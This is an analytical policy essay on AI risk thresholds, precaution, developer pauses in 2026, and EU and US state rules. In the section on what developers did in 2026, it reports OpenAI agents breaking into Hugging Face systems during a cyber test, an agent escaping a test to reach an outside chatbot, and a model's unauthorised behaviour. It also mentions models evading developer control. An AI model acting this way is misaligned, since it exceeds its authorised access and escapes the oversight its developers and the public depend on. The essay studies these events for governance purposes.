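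Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that good practice at one company spreads because rivals copy whatever attracts staff and customers. If he is right, a company that halts alone prevents more than its own share of the harm. But a halt that costs $500 million a week is much harder to copy than a cheap practice that helps with recruitment.

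Suppose *p* is 3 per cent, safeguards cost $100 million, and a $20 million test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Testing first costs $23 million on average, which is $20 million for the test plus a 3 per cent chance of paying for the safeguards. Testing first is the better choice if it gives a clear answer before the release date. Often it won't. Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Releasing the model with safeguards, such as a filter, and continuing to test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, costs more than testing first but avoids a period without protection.

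### The case against precaution

The argument for acting on weak evidence has a long history in environmental law. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions of this precautionary principle forbid an activity until someone proves it safe. Raman and colleagues similarly ask for policies that prevent intolerable harm, rather than safeguards added afterward.

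The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it could have treated. People think the principle tells them what to do, he says, only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

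This objection applies well to AI models with strong hacking abilities, because network defenders want the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. Holding back a model uses up some of that time. The formula can account for this by adding the lost protection to the cost. If a measure costs $100 million and also leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack that defenders with the model would have stopped, its real cost is $150 million and the break-even probability rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent.

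Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution. When the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, he accepts that regulators should give it special weight, provided they also consider the costs and risks of preventing it. Thresholds for intolerable risk should follow both parts of this rule.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover what is dangerous mostly by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so a society that permits no trial without a guarantee against error gives up the knowledge and wealth that would have made it safer. When people can't predict which hazard will strike, he preferred that they build a general ability to recover. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, favouring making society more resilient over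 restricting models on the basis of speculative probabilities.

Wildavsky's argument is strong where mistakes are small, visible and correctable. For example, OpenAI learned a great deal about containing its agents from agents that escaped. The argument is much weaker for a pathogen or for open weights, where the first serious error may be permanent. It also supports some precautions. Anthropic put filters on Opus 4 early partly to find out how the filters fail in daily use, which is learning by trial in Wildavsky's sense.

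False alarms are a problem even for a regulator who makes no mistakes. If a regulator acts whenever *p* reaches 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 actions at that level will be unnecessary. The policy is still worthwhile because the remaining action prevents a loss of $10 billion, but the public will see many warnings of disasters that never happen. Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the earlier warnings had been false. AI regulators could limit the damage from false alarms by stating the probability in each warning, so that the public doesn't take a 1 per cent chance of disaster to mean that the model is dangerous.

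Precaution also delays benefits, which can be as large as the harms. If a model would speed up the search for a vaccine, halting it may lead to deaths that no incident report records. The formula can obscure this when the possible loss is extremely large. With $10 trillion at stake, a one-in-100,000 chance justifies spending $100 million, and almost any pandemic scenario can be assigned a probability that high. But someone could describe an equally improbable scenario in which the delayed model prevents a pandemic. A regulator that counts tiny probabilities of harm must also count tiny probabilities of benefit, and below some level neither estimate means much.

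Together these objections are a good argument against halting models on little evidence. They are much weaker against filters, which preserve most of the models' benefits, can be removed later and produce evidence while they run.

### Why waiting for evidence also carries risk

A regulator's decision to wait has an expected cost, even though it may look cautious. If there is a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, a regulator that waits a year for a study accepts an expected loss of $200 million.

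*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is irreplaceable but argues that a very high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Researchers can document a harm that happens every day much more easily than one that is new, rare or hard to measure. The paper compares the debate over AI with those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

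The comparison is limited because scientists already had strong evidence about smoking by then, and nothing similar exists for AI-assisted pandemics. The point about incentives is stronger, because AI companies own the models, run most of the tests and decide what outsiders may see. If regulators act only on proof of danger, a company benefits from looking less closely. It also benefits from running small trials if only a statistically significant result counts against a model.

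One proposed remedy is to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document models and report incidents. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a July 2025 article in *Science* by Bommasani and colleagues, likewise calls for policy that generates evidence as well as using it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. This approach has the widest agreement in the debate, since people who fear premature regulation also want better data. But evidence gathered later doesn't help a company that must decide this month what to do with a model it has already trained.

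By late 2026 some large developers had moved towards acting first and refining later. In its October proposals, OpenAI said it did not want perfect to become "the enemy of good" and asked governments to set consensus safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. Raman and colleagues had asked for something close to this in early 2025 with their "good, not perfect" thresholds. The remaining dispute is about blocking models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says that regulators cannot avoid contested judgement calls about blocking a model given the current science of risk assessment. He would still give governments that power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

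### What developers did in 2026

Companies began to stop work voluntarily in the summer of 2026, which provides some evidence of what makes them do so. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

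The next step was OpenAI's precautionary classification of its coming model, Astra. On 7 August, the company said early test results were so strong that it "cannot rule out" that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Every earlier model had stayed one level lower, at High. OpenAI isolated the test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every run in which the model acted as an agent. It halted any work on Astra that did not meet these controls and let other work on the model continue.

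OpenAI went further on 18 August, when it paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It cited the Hugging Face breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, which showed within a month that the precaution of 7 August had been right. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, on the condition that only a small group of testers would get its most powerful cyber tools (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

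The September pause followed the 20 September escape, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot, and had nothing to do with a capability threshold. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the pause also covered tool use by the newest models but left ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other developers running. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run, although the run's reward system already penalised such escapes. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model to its assigned task. Abandoning the old run was a real loss for OpenAI, even though customers never saw it.

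While that pause was in force, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but outsiders had no way to check when it reached that point.

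Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. It would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, but Amodei did not give this as the reason for the delay.

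| Step | What stopped | Stated reason | Did a threshold prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new controls | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Yes |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Some frontier training | Hugging Face breach and evidence about Astra | Partly |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the newest models | An agent's escape | No |
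| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | No capability threshold; an internal "bar" |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | A new internal standard for security and alignment | No capability threshold |

Only one of the five steps, the narrowest, was taken solely because of a capability threshold. Visible failures did more to stop work. This supports Wildavsky's view of how people learn, but also shows the limits of relying on it. An agent's escape from a test warns a company while the damage is still small, but a model that gives someone the last piece of knowledge needed for a biological weapon might do so without any warning. In that case, a company that waits for incidents would not stop in time.

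Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticised the summer's slowdowns for being improvised. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent incidents.

### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are usually only months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is poor evidence of what the delay will cost.

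Lifland estimates a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. His group's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because only pretraining stops, while research continues and later training can use its results.

But the estimate measures only one benefit of the delay. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. If it succeeds, the next model will be safer whenever dangerous capabilities arrive; otherwise, the delay will have gained only two or three days.

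Olle Häggström doubts that slowing down is enough. He compares AI developers to people driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that they should stop the car, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. The comparison is persuasive if developers would get no warning before they crossed the threshold, but if tests or minor incidents give some warning, going slower leaves more time to stop. Amodei believes that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are large. Lifland's group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

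### Rules for the undecided case

Amodei's essay also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait avoids some of the difficulty of proving a crossing because nobody would have to show that the model was dangerous, though someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

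Such a wait would have a larger effect than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait after every new model would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day one. They explain that research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their agreement with Lifland is weaker support than it appears, because both used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up.

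Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, and doubts that blocking models at capability thresholds would work as well. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than a model's capabilities. But a cap limits research in general and would do nothing about a finished model that might help someone build a weapon, so regulators would still need a rule for cases where they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

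A threshold could include that rule from the start. Evaluators would give a probability with their verdict, and the threshold would set a different response for each level of probability. With the costs in the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of a harmful crossing would trigger filters, and only a 20 per cent chance would trigger a four-week halt. The threshold could also set a date by which evaluators must confirm the classification, withdraw it or explain what evidence is still missing. Anthropic's policy in 2025 specified what to do when in doubt but set no such date, and a year later the doubt about the weapons threshold remained.

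## Who should set the line, and what the law now requires

Anthropic wrote its own rule for doubtful cases and could decide how long to leave them unresolved. There is good reason to let developers draw such lines, because they know their models best, hold the test records and run most of the experiments. But they gain from releasing a model, while other people bear most of the risk. Governments have the standing to decide how much risk the public should accept, but they see less of the evidence and employ few people who can judge it.

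The conflict of interest can affect an honest developer too. Suppose delaying a model would cost the company $500 million and its users another $500 million. The delay would prevent a possible disaster costing $10 billion, of which the company would pay only $1 billion. The delay is worthwhile for society if the probability of disaster is above 10 per cent ($1 billion / $10 billion), but for the company only if it is above 50 per cent ($500 million / $1 billion). At 30 per cent, a company that considered only its own costs would release the model, though the public would be better off if it waited. Regulators can be too cautious, because people are more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

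Experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. They held developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing those risks. This finding leaves open how developers and governments should divide that responsibility.

### What experts want

In 2024, researchers asked 76 experts, in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure and discrimination, to judge 27 ways of reducing large-scale risks from AI. Between 51 and 78 per cent, depending on the risk, supported having third parties set the thresholds. The three measures that stood out were instead incident reporting, risk assessments before release and third-party audits before release. The experts seem to have been more confident that third parties should audit models than that they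 should set the thresholds.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked about this more directly in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the mean ratings for statements about who should set thresholds and who should verify whether a model exceeds them.

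| Task | Who should do it | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Set thresholds | AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Set thresholds | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Set thresholds | Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Set thresholds | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Verify | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
| Verify | State actors | 0.89 |
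| Verify | AI companies | 0.79 |

Participants clearly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone, and their agreement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) was among the strongest in the survey. Their support for panels is harder to interpret. A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people is easy to agree with because it excludes nobody, but someone still has to decide when its members disagree. Participants were neutral about a more specific arrangement, in which governments set outer limits and companies fill in the details.

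The survey also has limits. At most 128 people answered the question about who should set thresholds, and only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and they say this may have implied that thresholds were one.

Some participants doubted that the public knows enough about the technology to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask a citizens' panel which test score is dangerous, but a much weaker reason not to ask how many expected deaths a year would be too many, because that is a question about values.

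### Measurable tiers in the European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring a threshold that outsiders could apply. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can show that they comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a provider complies with the Act.

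Under the Code, a company must define "systemic risk tiers" for the risks that the Code specifies. For any other risk the company identifies, it may use different criteria if tiers are not suitable. The tiers are capability thresholds, though a company may add other measures, such as risk estimates. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, so a company that passes its last tier can't carry on without defining another. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached.

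The company must then apply a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The Code's examples include models that improve after testing, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and users who get around safeguards. A toxicologist would turn most of these doubts into separate factors, but the Code contains no factors and no method for choosing them. Two companies could therefore leave margins of two and ten points below the same 25-point threshold, and both could call their margins appropriate.

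A company could also set a measurable tier far too high. The Code partly guards against this by requiring companies to justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. But companies can estimate that risk in qualitative terms, such as "moderate" or "critical", which gives a regulator less to challenge.

Under the Code, a company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, as necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

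The Commission's AI Office can check each company's reasoning. It receives the company's unredacted framework and, before a release, a report that justifies the decision to release the model and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Outside evaluators also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code goes "far beyond current industry practices".

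The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

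Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter intended it to apply to about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That is about two to seven evaluators per company, and each company may release several models a year. A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 staff for supervising these models by 2030.

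The Code also doesn't cover every company. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, but Meta had not signed. The AI Act still binds Meta, which must show compliance another way. Regulators would then have to compare a company that uses measurable tiers with one that may not.

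### California's 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, the first of three similar state laws, does contain numbers. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

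The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists the harm and the three kinds of behaviour as four alternatives, but the law requires the harm and one of the behaviours. Even a ransomware attack that costs $2 billion therefore wouldn't meet the condition for cyberattacks if a gang directed the model step by step, because humans would be overseeing the model. For the same reason, the definition would exclude much of the human-directed cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues compared with the $1 billion figure.

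The Act also sets its own base case by excluding the risk from information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answer. Raman and colleagues wanted a similar rule.

The two numbers specify how severe the harm must be, but not how likely. One evaluator might consider a yearly chance of one in 1,000 "material", while another might require one in 20. New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, used a narrower test that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few people would call a disaster with a 5 per cent chance probable, even though the risk is foreseeable.

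The figures appear to be conventions, since the number of people changed while legislators were working on the bill. An early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives it as 100 and a later one gives it as 50, with the $1 billion unchanged. If 50 deaths or serious injuries are as serious as $1 billion in damage, each death or injury counts as much as $20 million in damage. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a far higher threshold for catastrophe, for example a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which implies only $100,000 per death.

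A marker set by convention is good enough for deciding which risks a developer must write about, and SB 53 uses one to define what the developer's framework must cover. The developer sets its own thresholds for identifying models with dangerous capabilities. The Act does not forbid anyone to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

### Penalties for breaking one's own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The state can impose civil penalties on a developer that violates its own framework, but not on one whose thresholds are merely weaker than everyone else's, because the Act sets no common threshold. Developers only have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's best practices.

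One reason for this design is that a court can more easily establish that a company promised 30 test runs and did 10 than settle how dangerous a model is. Another is that California wanted evidence before it wrote stricter rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The researchers expect that evidence to inform later policies.

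The drawback is that a vague promise is harder to break. Suppose company A writes that it will not release a model that completes a simulated network attack in any of 30 runs. Company B writes that it "may consider" further safeguards if cyber risk becomes severe. Both then release a model that has completed the attack once. Company A has broken its framework, while company B has probably done nothing unlawful. A careful lawyer would advise company A to copy company B's wording, and many frameworks already contain such phrases.

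Publication reduces this problem because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two documents. A company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But a company can change a threshold that has become inconvenient. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so outsiders may learn of the change only after the release that the change was meant to allow.

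Only developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must have a framework. A new company with plenty of investment but little revenue could train an equally dangerous model without one. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. The state could discourage vague promises, for example by expecting developers to name the tests, the cutoff and the number of runs. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. California's November 2026 recommendations include baseline standards set by the state. With a baseline, company B in the example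 above could violate the law by having too weak a threshold, whatever its framework promised.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline helps officials respond to an incident, but it doesn't affect where developers set their thresholds.

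Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent third party to audit large developers every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had support from both parties, passing the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow, but the final text dropped the requirement.

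The auditors will check whether developers comply. They can find that a company skipped a test or used a much smaller computing budget than it had promised. But checking compliance can't show that a threshold is in the right place. In the earlier example, an auditor could find that company B had followed its framework perfectly.

Developers also hire their auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation could help, because an auditor would risk losing its licence as well as a client. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, the mean rating fell from 1.28 for accredited third parties to 0.46 when the statement also allowed unaccredited ones.

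The table compares the four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who sets the threshold? | Must it be measurable? | Who checks? | What follows a crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The company | Yes, for the main risks | The AI Office, with some access for outside evaluators | No release or further development until the company finds the risk acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | The company | No | State officials, mainly from reports; no compulsory audit | What the company's framework says |
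| New York, RAISE Act | The company | No | State officials, mainly from reports; no compulsory audit | What the company's framework says |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The company | No | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | What the company's framework says |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all of them. This standard covers what companies must write and report. In all four sets of rules, the company still sets the threshold, which is close to the arrangement the surveyed experts rejected most strongly. The EU departs most from that arrangement because its regulator can dispute a company's reasons and order the company to reduce the risk.

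### When a government acts without a published line

In June 2026, the US federal government showed that it could stop a release without any of these mechanisms. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for testing models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

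The case is evidence that a government can act quickly when it has the legal power and the will. No company had to agree that its model had crossed a threshold, and nobody had to finish a trial with hundreds of participants. If the models had posed an imminent danger, those 19 days could have been very valuable.

But the government had not published a threshold that would trigger a withdrawal, so Anthropic could not have tested its models against one beforehand, and other developers could not tell whether their own models might also be withdrawn. Outsiders also had no standard for judging the models' return. Better safeguards, new evidence or a political bargain could have explained it, each with different implications for the next model.

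Without a published threshold, outsiders also cannot check whether the government treated companies alike. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, while Anthropic had to withdraw its models. The difference may have been justified if GPT-5.6 was less dangerous.

Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. Describing exactly what a model can do might help attackers, and some evidence may be classified. But a government can publish the standard and keep the evidence confidential. It could announce, for example, that it will restrict any model that independently completes an attack on a well-defended network, then show the test records only to the company and to reviewers with security clearance. As of early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration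 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

In October, the White House and leading AI companies took a gentler approach with a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a path towards self-regulation and welcomes much of it, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Companies can agree on a voluntary standard faster than Congress can pass a law, but they can also abandon it when a competitor does, and are most likely to do so when a threshold would block a release.

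### Fixed numbers or standards that can change

A number in a statute is clear, applies to everyone and is hard to change quietly, but it can become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is covered in the EU but not in California. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code warned that the EU's fixed compute threshold may soon stop working well.

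California's law has a process for updating its numbers. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review every year which models and developers the law should cover, and consider whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The review also doesn't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the thresholds that developers set, which matter more for deciding whether a risk is tolerable.

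The alternative is to let a technical body set the details. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that a British law delegate technical decisions, including those about thresholds, because AI and safety practices change quickly. It also recommends that the UK's AI Security Institute not become the regulator, since enforcement might undermine the trust it needs as an independent tester. One body would then develop the tests and another would decide how to act on the results.

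Delegating the choice of threshold only moves the conflict of interest, because companies want to hire the few people who understand frontier models well. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works for the California office that receives developers' incident reports. This doesn't show that any of them was biased, but a regulator that draws on such a small group needs conflict-of-interest rules and should publish its reasons so that outsiders can dispute them.

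The best division of responsibility separates the value judgments in a threshold from the measurement. A legislature could decide that no model may add more than a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people. A technical agency would then decide which test results indicate that a model exceeds this limit. Once models scored near the maximum on a test, the agency could replace it without reopening the debate about how many deaths are acceptable.

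For biological weapons, nobody can yet make that conversion reliably, so the agency would have to rely partly on judgement. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work on a shared standard for risk tiers, recommends numerical tiers where possible and systematic qualitative models where not. The agency's judgement would still have advantages over a company's, because it would apply to every developer and the people making it would not profit from the release.

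A revisable standard also needs protection against revision at the wrong moment. The agency could announce changes in advance, publish how existing models would fare under the old and new versions, and judge any model already under review by the old version. It would need an exception for tightening a threshold in an emergency. Loosening one is rarely as urgent, so a developer with a finished model can usually wait for the next review.
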